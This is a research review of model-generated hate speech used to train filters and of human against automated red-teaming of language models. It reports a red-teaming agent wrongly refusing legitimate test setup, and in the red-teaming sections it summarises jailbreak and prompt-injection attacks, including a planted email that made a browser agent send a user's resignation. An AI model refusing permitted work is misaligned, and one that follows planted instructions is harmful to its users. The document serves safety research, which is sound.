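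Casula and colleagues also listed the ten words most characteristic of hateful posts about each kind of identity, for both the original and the paraphrased posts. None of the slurs in the original lists appeared in the paraphrased ones, which had words such as "individuals", "woman" and "homosexual" instead. A filter trained on the paraphrased text could learn to treat the word "homosexual" as a sign of hate and block harmless posts that contain it.

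### Why classifiers trained on the paraphrases did better

The paraphrases worked better than the originals as training data for classifying unfamiliar posts, although all this suggests they would work poorly. The researchers trained classifiers on each kind of text and tested them on held-out posts from the original collection, tweets about other topics, and HateCheck, a set of sentences written to expose the weaknesses of hate speech filters. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of hateful posts a classifier catches with the share of the posts it flags that are hateful. The scores here average the F1 for hateful and harmless posts, and 1 is perfect.

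| Training data | Original collection | Other tweets | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| All usable paraphrases | 0.754–0.772 | 0.675–0.687 | 0.603–0.665 |
| Paraphrases that passed a label check | 0.802–0.808 | 0.525–0.539 | 0.346–0.371 |
| Real posts and all usable paraphrases | 0.809–0.812 | 0.583–0.593 | 0.558–0.619 |

The paraphrases raised F1 by up to 0.18 on the other tweets and by up to 0.28 on HateCheck, though Casula and colleagues give the HateCheck figure as 0.30. They attribute the gains to the fact that researchers often collect hate speech by searching for keywords. A classifier trained on real posts learns to look for those words, but it has to learn something else from paraphrases without the slurs.

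The label check supports this. For that row, the researchers threw out every paraphrase that a classifier trained on real posts no longer labelled the same way. This removed most of the hateful examples and nearly all of the improvement, so the useful texts were ones that classifier got wrong.

Mislabeled training data could instead explain the gains. A paraphrase kept the label of its original even when the model had made it harmless. A classifier that learns to call mild text hateful will probably flag more of everything, which helps on tests where the old classifier missed most of the hate. The published scores don't separate the two explanations. The last row of the table is the most useful for a developer, because adding paraphrases to real posts barely lowered performance on the original collection and kept much of the gain elsewhere.

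Later work by two of the same researchers suggests that the gain may have little to do with the models' skill. In *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, Casula and Tonelli added about 30,000 artificial posts to 1,000 real ones. Some came from language models, including Llama 3.1, and others from a simple program that swapped, inserted or deleted words in the real posts. The simple program gave better results for nearly every targeted group. On HateCheck sentences about women, F1 for hateful text was 0.142 without any additions, 0.400 with the word edits and at most 0.297 with model-written posts. When asked for a post about a particular kind of identity, the models usually got the label right, but even the best of them wrote about the requested identity only 72% of the time.

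### Counting insults

Models that don't soften their language still write differently from people, so softening can't be the whole difference. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito that had been altered with other researchers' methods so that they no longer refused. They wanted to train a detoxifier, a model that rewrites abuse politely while keeping the meaning, which requires pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. They took a dataset in which people had supplied the toxic half and replaced that half with toxic versions that models wrote from neutral sentences. They made a second group of datasets by having the models add abuse to negative film reviews.

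They then trained the same small model on each set and tested it on human-written abuse. The joint score combines how well the output avoids toxicity, keeps the meaning and reads as fluent English:

| Source of the toxic sentences | Distinct insults | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 390 | 0.481 |
| Models, from neutral sentences (five sets) | 293–367 | 0.428–0.459 |
| Models, from film reviews (five sets) | 326–386 | 0.322–0.362 |

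The models repeated themselves heavily. The most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times, while one Qwen3 model used its most common one 15,413 times. Pletenev and colleagues conclude that this narrow vocabulary is the root cause of the lower scores.

Their own figures give that explanation little support. The model-written set with the most distinct insults, 386, scored 0.338, while the one with the fewest, 293, scored 0.451. Across all ten model-written sets, those with more distinct insults tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.62). Most of that correlation comes from the difference between the sets made from film reviews and those made from neutral sentences, and among the five neutral-sentence sets it is about zero.

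How evenly a writer uses different insults doesn't seem to explain how well the detoxifiers score. Among the five most common toxic words the paper lists for each writer, the top word makes up 42% of uses for people, 41% for the smaller Llama 3 model and 56% for the larger Qwen3 model. Llama is about as varied as people by this measure, yet detoxifiers trained on Qwen's text scored higher with both kinds of source sentence.

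A better explanation for the worst scores is that the detoxifiers trained on film reviews failed to preserve meaning. Their similarity scores were 0.472 to 0.559, compared with 0.634 for the detoxifier trained on human data. The researchers suggest that adding abuse to a review that was already negative often distorted what it said. Film reviews are also a different kind of text from the test sentences. Detoxifiers trained on the sets made from neutral sentences preserved meaning about as well as the one trained on human data, but their scores still fell by 5% to 11%. A narrow vocabulary may well explain part of that fall. Testing this would require varying the vocabulary while holding the source sentences and the model constant.

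### Refusal

The altered models in that experiment show that models can be repetitive without safety training. Safety training does cause a separate problem by making many models refuse to write abuse or write only a mild version of it.

In *ToxiLab* (2024), which tested older open models, the 13-billion-parameter Llama model produced usable examples of political content at least 85% of the time but usable hate speech no more than 10% of the time. Gemma refused to write hate speech altogether. *ToxiGAN* (2026) found a similar problem in newer models. GPT-4 and Llama 3 failed or were reluctant to write explicitly toxic text, even with prompts designed to elicit it.

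*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) shows the effect of removing refusals. An uncensored model rewrote 200 harmful posts from the message board 4chan, and OpenAI's moderation tool still rated 184 of the rewrites as harmful. That is a far higher share than among the paraphrases Casula and colleagues collected, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because people judged those paraphrases and 4chan posts may be more extreme. Safety training is probably not the only cause of softening. Mistral and Mixtral lacked the official safeguards Llama 2 had, yet they softened the posts only slightly less than it did.

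Refusal also affects people who use models to run whole red-teaming exercises. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda's team at the security firm Dreadnode built an agent that chooses attacks, runs them and scores the results. He told Help Net Security, in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, that the agent sometimes refused to set up a legitimate test because the underlying model classified the tester's goal as harmful. The most heavily safety-trained models refused requests in sensitive categories such as self-harm and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The team therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge.

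The categories in which a model refuses to write attacks are often the ones where a failure would do the most damage. A lab can avoid this problem by training its own attacker, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Outside testers mostly have to pick a model that will comply, and that model may not write realistic or varied attacks.

### Do all models write alike?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models have surprisingly similar habits, which makes switching between them a poor cure for repetition. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. None of the requests was for abuse. In 79% of cases, the answers one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same. Answers from different models had average similarities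 of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Jiang and colleagues don't establish why models' answers are so similar. Shared training data, safety training and contamination by other models' output are all possible causes. They also tried min-p, a way of choosing words that is meant to increase variety, but 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity score above 0.8. Pletenev and colleagues had used the same method to make their insults more varied.

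Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that nobody measured how similar people's answers would be. Two answers to one request share a subject and a format, which makes them similar even when the ideas differ. Using the original data, they compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, although the published pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often. They also argue that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety, in which case we can learn little about other remedies from its failure.

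In a test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of their 750 metaphors for time compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be copying a human habit. Rewording the request, for instance by asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images, made the answers more varied by embedding-based measures. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. A developer who varies an attacker model's instructions could likewise get new wording for much the same abuse.

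### Personas from real hateful posts

The dataset in *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to make model-written abuse varied and realistic. The researchers started with posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for extreme and hateful discussion. GPT-4o read each of 305,616 posts and described the sort of person who would write it. The researchers removed near-duplicates, added 200,000 general-purpose personas and picked 2,285 that were as unlike each other as possible. Eight models then took on each persona and wrote short monologues about 34 groups of people. This produced 791,283 usable texts, and six automated judges voted on whether each was hateful.

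When GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts, using personas raised the average distance between them from 0.42 to 0.58. The finished collection was also more varied than an earlier model-written one for 32 of the 34 groups. The personas drawn from 4chan produced hateful text about three times as often as the general ones, but their texts were less varied, so the researchers needed both kinds.

These texts were also much harder to recognise as model-written. In a test with equal numbers of human and model-written texts, annotators identified the source correctly 59.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They mistook 59% of the model-written texts for human ones, while annotators in the 2024 study mistook only about one in ten. The 2024 annotators were specialists, which may explain part of the difference. People still rated the real posts as more natural (4.47 out of 5, compared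 with 4.06).

The models still softened or refused requests for hateful text. Only 13.9% of the texts counted as hateful, partly because half the prompts asked for positive views. But Llama 3.1 refused almost nothing and still wrote hateful text only 18.7% of the time. Even if all of that came from the negative prompts, at most 38% of its negative monologues were hateful. When the researchers asked three commercial models for hateful text directly, without a persona, the models refused between 96% and 100% of requests. In the full pipeline, those three models supplied only about 5% of the hateful texts. The rest came from five smaller open models, so the collection mostly reflects how the more compliant models write.

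Zhang and colleagues selected 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, and used them to train filters. They report improvements for every filter that they trained further on this data. Their average covers four tests, however, and one of the four consists of model-written hate speech. Separating it from the three sets of human-written posts gives a different picture (F1, in percent):

| Filter | Human-written tests, before | After | Model-written test, before | After |
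|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 77.1 | 76.3 | 82.7 | 87.1 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 73.8 | 73.8 | 79.4 | 87.8 |
| Detoxify-BERT | 69.6 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 86.8 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 69.1 | 69.8 | 78.1 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 75.9 | 78.3 | 85.8 |

The first four filters had already been trained on existing collections of toxic or hateful text. The new data made them much better at catching hate speech written by models, but only slightly changed how well they caught hate speech written by people. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model with no such training, improved a great deal on both. Model-written abuse therefore seems to be a good substitute for human data when a developer has none, but seems to add much less when the developer has plenty. Cardiff-RoBERTa was trained on 13 earlier datasets, and if any of them overlap with the tests, its starting score is too high and the comparison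 understates how much the new data helps.

The method did well on recent kinds of hate, though people had to name the topics first. The researchers wrote prompts for six topics, including hostility over Covid masks and the war in Ukraine, and generated 540 labelled examples. Training on these raised Llama 3.1's overall F1 on the six topics from 61.0 to 76.7.

PersonaHate also gives some evidence that models don't all write alike. With the training set held at 10,000 texts, drawing them from eight models instead of one raised average F1 by 3.9 points, so the differences between models were large enough to be useful.

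The experiments can't show how close the collection comes to human variety. They mainly compare its diversity with that of other model-written text, and no filter was trained on an equal amount of human-written abuse under the same conditions. Human writing also remains the starting point, since more than half of the selected personas came from real posts. Those posts date from 2016 to 2019, so any slang or coded insult that has appeared since would have to come from the models themselves. Zhang and colleagues say that their data shouldn't replace human-written tests and that synthetic data alone may not fully capture real hate speech.

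### Whether current models still have these faults

Better prompts and models seem able to largely fix the clumsy politeness of 2024. Repetition may be harder to fix, though the two studies that suggest this did not look at abuse. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that human text was more varied than model-written text, and that larger models wrote no more varied text than smaller ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested newer models, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had reported.

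Newer models can also use a more varied vocabulary without writing more like people. Kendro and Maloney (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared the vocabulary of four ChatGPT models with that of 240 people. The most recent model, ChatGPT-4.5, had a more varied vocabulary than the older ones, but it and o4-mini were the furthest from the human pattern. This difference could matter as much for a filter as a lack of variety.

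*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) compared real cyberbullying conversations with model-written ones. In both, bullies and their supporters were more toxic than victims, but the models made the supporters noticeably milder than they were in real conversations. A filter trained on the model-written conversations might detect bullies but miss their supporters.

Further training on human writing seems to help. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), models trained on real tweets came closer to human style on almost every feature measured, and *ToxiLab* reported more varied and subtler abuse after similar training. This still requires human writing, but developers can use existing posts instead of having people write new abuse.

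The 2024 hand check of paraphrases hasn't been repeated with the strongest current models. PersonaHate is recent, but eight small or ageing models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, generated its text. A good test would give current models, with and without safety training, the same real posts, and have people check whether the hostility, the target and the slang survive. It would also need fresh human paraphrases for comparison, because people asked to reword a post might soften it too. Those paraphrases may be hard to collect. When Schaeffer and colleagues paid crowdworkers for a small set of human answers to the study's prompts, they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models, and they left the results out.

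## Human and automated attackers compared

Convincing abuse is useful for training a filter, but an attack also has to make the target model misbehave. Several studies have counted how often people and automated attackers succeed at this. People did much better in an early study, while a model led by a similar margin in a recent one. Much of the margin in both studies comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

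### Long conversations against single messages

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red-teamers attack four defended versions of a small Llama 3 model. The red-teamers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench in an ordinary chat window. Each person had 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same one independently. Another person and a GPT-4o judge then checked the apparent successes. The red-teamers' success rate exceeded 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates for automated attacks. The developers of one version, CYGNET, had reported 0% for automated attacks, but the red-teamers reached 70.4%.

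The researchers ran six automated attacks themselves on the other three versions. Even when they counted a request as broken if any of the six worked, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. However, Li and colleagues say human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which red-teams models commercially, so their employer stood to gain from evidence that people are worth the money.

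Every automated attack in the study had to succeed with a single message, while people could hold a conversation. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one message. People may have won because they were better attackers, or because any attacker does better with several messages. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison, and suggest limiting people to one message in a future study. But some of the automated attacks had an advantage too, because they used the model's internal workings, which the red-teamers couldn't see.

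Conversation seems to account for part of the gap. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared conversations with single messages aimed at the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt each, and the conversations exposed more failures. *MT-JailBench* (2026) adds that when one conversational attack beats another, the reason may be better messages, better decisions about when to retry or change course, or more attempts.

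Models soon began to hold such conversations too. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues at Meta, 2024) gave an attacker model a harmful goal and descriptions of seven techniques, and told it to review the target's last reply before writing its next message. Each conversation could run to five messages. With ten conversations per goal, the attacker succeeded at least once on 97% of 100 goals against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. It did much better with several messages than with one.

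This probably narrowed the gap, but it is impossible to tell by how much, because Pavlova and colleagues ran no human comparison, used a different set of goals and attacked models without the added defences that Scale AI's red-teamers had faced. They took the seven techniques from human testing and published research. They present their system as a way to cover known risks at scale, leaving people free to explore new ones.

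Human and automated attackers are often tested under different conditions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that human exercises typically test chatbots through a chat window, while automated ones attack many kinds of system through programming interfaces.

Li and colleagues also found that automated testing may rank defences wrongly. CYGNET looked stronger than another defence, RR, under automated attack, but people broke CYGNET more often than RR. The automated figures for CYGNET came from its own developers, so the reversal isn't certain.

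Skill at persuading a model doesn't seem to be enough when the subject is highly technical. The researchers tried to recover hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had been trained to forget it. Human red-teamers beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points on 43 questions, but they had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. The researchers therefore lifted the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work. Even then, the red-teamers succeeded less often than they had on HarmBench.

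### Twenty-nine shared scenarios

A year later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) made a much more closely matched comparison, testing human attackers and an automated search on the same 29 scenarios. In each, the attacker planted instructions in outside text that an AI assistant would read. The scenarios paired several models with several published defences. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The automated search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, guided by the target's replies and another model's scores. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

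| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| The two other individuals who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The human participants had a 100% success rate, but a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, so the figure reflects the attempts of perhaps hundreds of people. The automated search had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and think several independent runs could have improved its results significantly.

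The search did nearly as well as the best individual. It succeeded in 20 of the 29 scenarios (69%), while the best person succeeded in about 22 (75%). Only three people tried every scenario, too few to show how a typical expert would do.

People also spread their effort unevenly, which can greatly distort a success rate. In one of the competition's challenges, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and 23.8% succeeded after the organisers added a filter called PromptGuard. The filter is very unlikely to have made the model so much easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who tried each version and what they had already learned.

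The rules may also have held people back. Participants scored more points for shorter attacks, and the organisers paid $200 for the shortest one that worked on each challenge. To score at all, an attack had to let the assistant finish the user's original task, a requirement the search didn't have. The researchers ignored this requirement when they compared people with the search, but participants had still written their attacks to meet it.

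Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers can't yet rely entirely on automated attacks. Their results support this if the alternative is a large crowd competing for prizes. The case for using a single red-teamer is much weaker, because one run of a fairly simple program beat two of the three people who tried everything.

### People with and without scripts

A much larger dataset appears to favour automation. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a platform where people try to extract secrets from protected models or make them break their rules. The data covers 30 challenges over 400 days. The researchers counted how often a user eventually solved a challenge that they had tried:

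| How the user worked | User-challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| With both | 187 | 63.1% |
| With any automation (the two rows above combined) | 347 | 69.5% |

Automation here may mean only that a user ran a script to try variations on a prompt. The comparison is therefore mostly between people who used tools and people who didn't, and it provides little evidence about what a model would do alone.

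Participants also chose their own method, and those who wrote scripts were probably more skilled and determined than those who didn't. The researchers first labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, so somebody who gave up after three tries counted against the manual group. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones eight, so persistence may explain a large part of automation's advantage.

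Differences in difficulty don't seem to explain the gap, since automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. But on many of those, only a few users automated anything. On the challenge that attracted the most users, people working by hand did slightly better, at 33% compared with 27%.

When people succeeded by hand, they were usually faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automation. Mulla and colleagues suggest that human intuition can quickly find a promising idea, especially on creative tasks. They also point out that people don't bother to automate a challenge they can solve in five minutes, which would produce the same pattern. Their breakdown by type of challenge doesn't fit the intuition explanation well, because people were faster by a median of 13 minutes on challenges that called for systematic exploration, where one would expect a script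 to do best.

The researchers worked for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and builds automated red-teaming agents. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) has since cited the 69.5% and 47.6% figures as a reason to hand the work to such agents. It also cites AIRTBench, a set of 70 challenges for models that attack without human direction. The best models solved up to 61% of them, and on difficult tasks they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators. This efficiency comparison is more relevant to replacing people, although it doesn't show whether models find what people would find.

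Dreadnode's Dheekonda was more cautious about the company's own agent. He told Help Net Security that nobody had formally compared it with expert humans. He thought skilled people were still better at long and subtle reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of attack. This is only his opinion, but it carries some weight because he builds the automated alternative.

### Attackers trained to attack

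The strongest evidence that a model can find attacks people have missed comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI reports that the attacker found "novel attack strategies" that had appeared in neither the company's human red-teaming campaign nor outside reports. A new class of attack found by its automated red-teaming also led OpenAI to retrain the browser's model and release an update.

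But OpenAI doesn't list or count the new strategies, or give the size of the human campaign. The automated attacker could also read the target's hidden reasoning, which the company doesn't show to outsiders. That access is sensible for a tool meant to find weaknesses early, but human testers with the same access might have found some of what the attacker found.

OpenAI later compared its most advanced attacker, GPT-Red, directly with people, using human results from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and that 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. OpenAI built an internal copy of the competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red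 succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

In the original competition, participants together broke even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), so OpenAI's figure of 13% for GPT-5.1 can't be the share of those scenarios in which anyone succeeded. It may be closer to the success rate of a typical human attack. OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-Red fits this reading, because an ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote one attack per scenario roughly matched the human red-teamers. In the 29-scenario study, the crowd scored 100% because a scenario counted as broken if any one person succeeded. This difference in counting could explain much of the apparent reversal between the two studies.

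GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and received fewer attempts than any other model. Participants saw disguised model names, so they couldn't draw on what they knew about particular models. Human and automated attackers also had very unequal resources. People competed for $40,000 in prizes, while OpenAI trained GPT-Red with compute on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs.

Despite these reservations, the results show a big change since 2024. By OpenAI's measure, an untrained general-purpose model with one try now performs about as well as the human attackers, and a trained one does far better. GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory. After practising on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, it achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

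Automated attackers may adapt less well than people to unfamiliar goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on familiar kinds of goal, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar ones. A developer who relied on such an attacker would get the least help with newly discovered harms.

Developers still use human attackers. OpenAI plans to continue human and third-party testing alongside GPT-Red. Gray Swan, which organised the competition that OpenAI copied, held further rounds in 2026, the latest in August. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, covers both this competition and an automated attacker.

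### What counts as a creative attack

To find out whether models can replace human creativity, researchers have to decide what would count as creative.

The most demanding standard for an attacker is inventing a wholly new strategy. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in their search's attacks that was missing from the research literature or the internet, though they judged this only "at a glance". OpenAI claims new strategies for its trained attacker on Atlas, and it also credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a "novel class" of attack that succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1.

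However, OpenAI's name for this class is also Dziemian and colleagues' name for the most successful strategy in their competition, which people used in 13,878 attempts. The two differ because OpenAI's version comes directly from the user, while the competition's version arrives in outside data. OpenAI also gives no date for the discovery, so the model may have found it before people did. But people were already using something very similar in late 2025, so this is a doubtful example of machine invention.

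Whether an attack counts as novel depends on how fine the categories are. Dziemian and colleagues used a model to describe the strategies in each submission, then grouped the more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters and eventually reduced these to 27 strategies. An attack that fits none of the 27 broad strategies would be remarkable, but one that only falls outside the narrow clusters might be a small variation on something familiar.

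Claims of novelty would be easier to check against a good record of what people already do. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gathered tactics from real attempts to get round chatbots' safeguards, some by hand and others with GPT-4. A developer could look for an attacker model's tactics in a collection like this, but it would need regular updates. Mulla and colleagues cite two studies, by Shen and colleagues and by Inie and colleagues, that describe the people who make such attempts as treating each prompt as a new puzzle and changing their techniques as defences improve.

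Combining known techniques in new ways is a more modest kind of creativity, and it suits models well. Pavlova and colleagues' attacker could use seven techniques over up to five messages. Even with only one technique per message, that allows 7⁵, or 16,807, sequences, far more than a person could try. But in practice, the great majority of the attacker's successful conversations with Llama 3.1 opened in the same way.

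Persistence can also uncover attacks that few people would find. One automated session on Crucible first succeeded on its 614th attempt. A person working by hand on a different challenge needed only 12 attempts, each building on the model's earlier replies. A developer needs to fix both weaknesses, even though the second attack looks more creative.

Human attackers also repeat themselves. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 came from one participant, who had found an unusually general attack and reused it with small changes. A smaller crowd could easily have missed it. The value of human red-teaming may therefore depend heavily on a few people, which can't be seen from an average success rate for humans.

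A developer may also learn more from a tester who finds one attack that works on a robust model than from one who finds dozens that work on a weak model. The 44 sampled attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken one of the weakest models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, never worked on Opus.

Real attackers also have a motive, and choose a victim and a setting to suit it. NIST, the US standards agency, values competitions between human red-teamers because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets. But the competitions test only part of this, because the organisers chose the goals. Dziemian and colleagues also showed participants the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause, which a real attacker would have had to discover or guess. Scale AI's red-teamers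 likewise worked from a fixed list. No person or model in these comparisons was asked to decide what was worth attacking.

An attack can be effective without an obvious motive. In OpenAI's published example from Atlas, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Someone with a personal grudge might want that, but a thief would probably try to steal the user's money instead. OpenAI doesn't say whether its staff or the attacker model came up with the idea.

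## Cultural context and lived experience

One participant in the KAIST experiment was a private tutor who had trouble finding work in a particular area. Older colleagues explained that parents there usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The participant wondered how those parents talked in private, and tested the chatbot by having it play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then phones a friend. In one reply, ChatGPT had the parent call the tutor shabby and unconfident, although the prompt had mentioned neither trait.

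The technique came from general templates that Kim and colleagues had given every participant, with examples from unrelated subjects. The participant added local knowledge of who looks down on whom, over what, and where they say so. Other participants set their tests in job interviews, blind dates and family meals. One argued that people who haven't experienced a stereotype "can't ask deeper questions". That is plausible, but the study included no outsiders for comparison, and participants judged their own success.

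### Knowing where to look

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tried to collect this kind of knowledge across Asia. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a November 2024 event for 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine countries. Another 308 people from seven countries joined an online round in December.

Before any testing, the experts listed the biases they knew from their own countries and voted on which mattered most. They started from nine categories, such as gender, religion and disability, to which the Indian experts added caste and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. The Vietnamese experts pointed out that age bias in their country favours the old over the young.

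They also collected coded expressions. The Chinese phrase "hit the porcelain" originally described elderly people who pretend to be hurt to get compensation. In Thai, "wat kids", or temple kids, are poor children. A tester who knew only the literal meanings would miss both references.

An open invitation doesn't necessarily attract people with the relevant cultural knowledge. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) was a public online challenge to find harmful pictures made by image generators. People in Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and Tunisia visited its website, but nobody in Africa submitted a prompt in the first round. In response, the organisers ran a campaign in sub-Saharan Africa for the second round.

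In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) recruited participants through universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. They modelled their interface on Nibbler's to compare the results. Their 524 participants submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful images, while Nibbler had 3,025 pairs from 104 people. Prompts about violence, sex and occupations came from every region, but other topics clustered by region, such as religion in India.

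Some of the harms did not fit existing lists. At a training session in Nigeria, participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because of a local association between cats and witchcraft. A list of harm categories written in California would probably not include this.

The comparison with Nibbler does not isolate the effect of location. Participants in the newer project attended workshops, and their supervisors gave them regular feedback. The researchers urged them to draw on their surroundings and everyday language, and showed supervisors examples of original and repetitive prompts. Recruiting people in Ghana without this coaching might have produced much less variety.

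### Recognising an insult

Local knowledge also helps people interpret a model's answers. One Singaporean tester asked a model in English to write a conversation between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named them Kok Wei, Siva and Razif. The tester recognized the names as those of a Chinese gambler, an Indian drunk and a Malay drug user, each matching a local stereotype that readers elsewhere may miss.

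A single answer of this kind is weak evidence about the model. If the model had picked one name from each group and assigned the crimes at random, all three would match the stereotypes one time in six. Somebody would have to repeat the request many times to find out whether the model favours that arrangement, and they would only think to do so after noticing the pattern.

Many of the harms that KAIST participants reported were similarly subtle. They marked 139 harmful behaviours in 81 replies. The most common, with 35 cases, was an assumption that regional universities are inferior. In one case, the chatbot politely remarked that students at top Seoul universities often serve as models of success for schoolchildren. In another 27 cases, the chatbot described discrimination as a fact without criticising it. These two kinds made up 45% of the total, and a judge model that checks for insults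 could easily miss both.

Such judgements might also reflect the mood of people who have just spent 45 minutes trying to provoke an insult. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, provides a better test because its raters had not written the conversations they rated, and because it compared members of the targeted groups with outsiders. In January 2024, 225 US-based red-teamers held 8,360 conversations in English with a proprietary model. A program assembled each person's instructions from up to five settings, including the rule to break, how aggressive to be and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which race or gender to target.

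Two raters then judged whether the model had broken the rule. When an attack concerned a particular group, the researchers normally chose raters from that group, but they deliberately gave some of the conversations to outsiders as well. The table shows how often each kind of rater thought that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule:

| Rule | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
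|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Group members were clearly more likely than outsiders to see hate speech. The difference for stereotypes could easily be chance, which is a little surprising, since stereotypes are supposed to be the subtler harm. The figures for the two rules combined are less reliable. *STAR* reports in its text that outsiders saw a violation in 30% of cases overall, but its tables give 38% or 39%. Even those figures are lower than the outsiders' rate for either rule alone, which shouldn't happen if the researchers simply pooled the two.

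The raters' written reasons help explain the difference. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to accept an answer because it carried a disclaimer, but they were also more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement. Yet the KAIST participants, all insiders, often considered that failure harmful too. Belonging to a targeted group therefore doesn't seem to produce one consistent standard.

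When two ratings were far apart, a third rater read both explanations and added another rating, and the researchers kept all three. A majority vote would have discarded the minority view and the reasons for it.

*STAR* also tested whether group members write better attacks. Group members broke the assigned rule 26% of the time and outsiders 29%, a difference that could be chance. In this study, lived experience had a clearer effect on how people judged answers than on how often their attacks worked. But American stereotypes about race and gender are widely known, and an outsider would probably find the tutoring scenario much harder to invent. The success rates also don't measure realism, which was one reason for asking group members to write attacks.

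### English and local languages

In Singapore, the experts tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and a version of Llama 3.1, in English and in Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai or Vietnamese. The online round added Tamil. IMDA told participants to behave like ordinary users and avoid tricks. They flagged answers that they considered biased, and annotators accepted or rejected each one. In the November event, the annotators accepted these shares:

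| Type of bias | English | Local languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Region or nationality | 48.9% | 64.8% |
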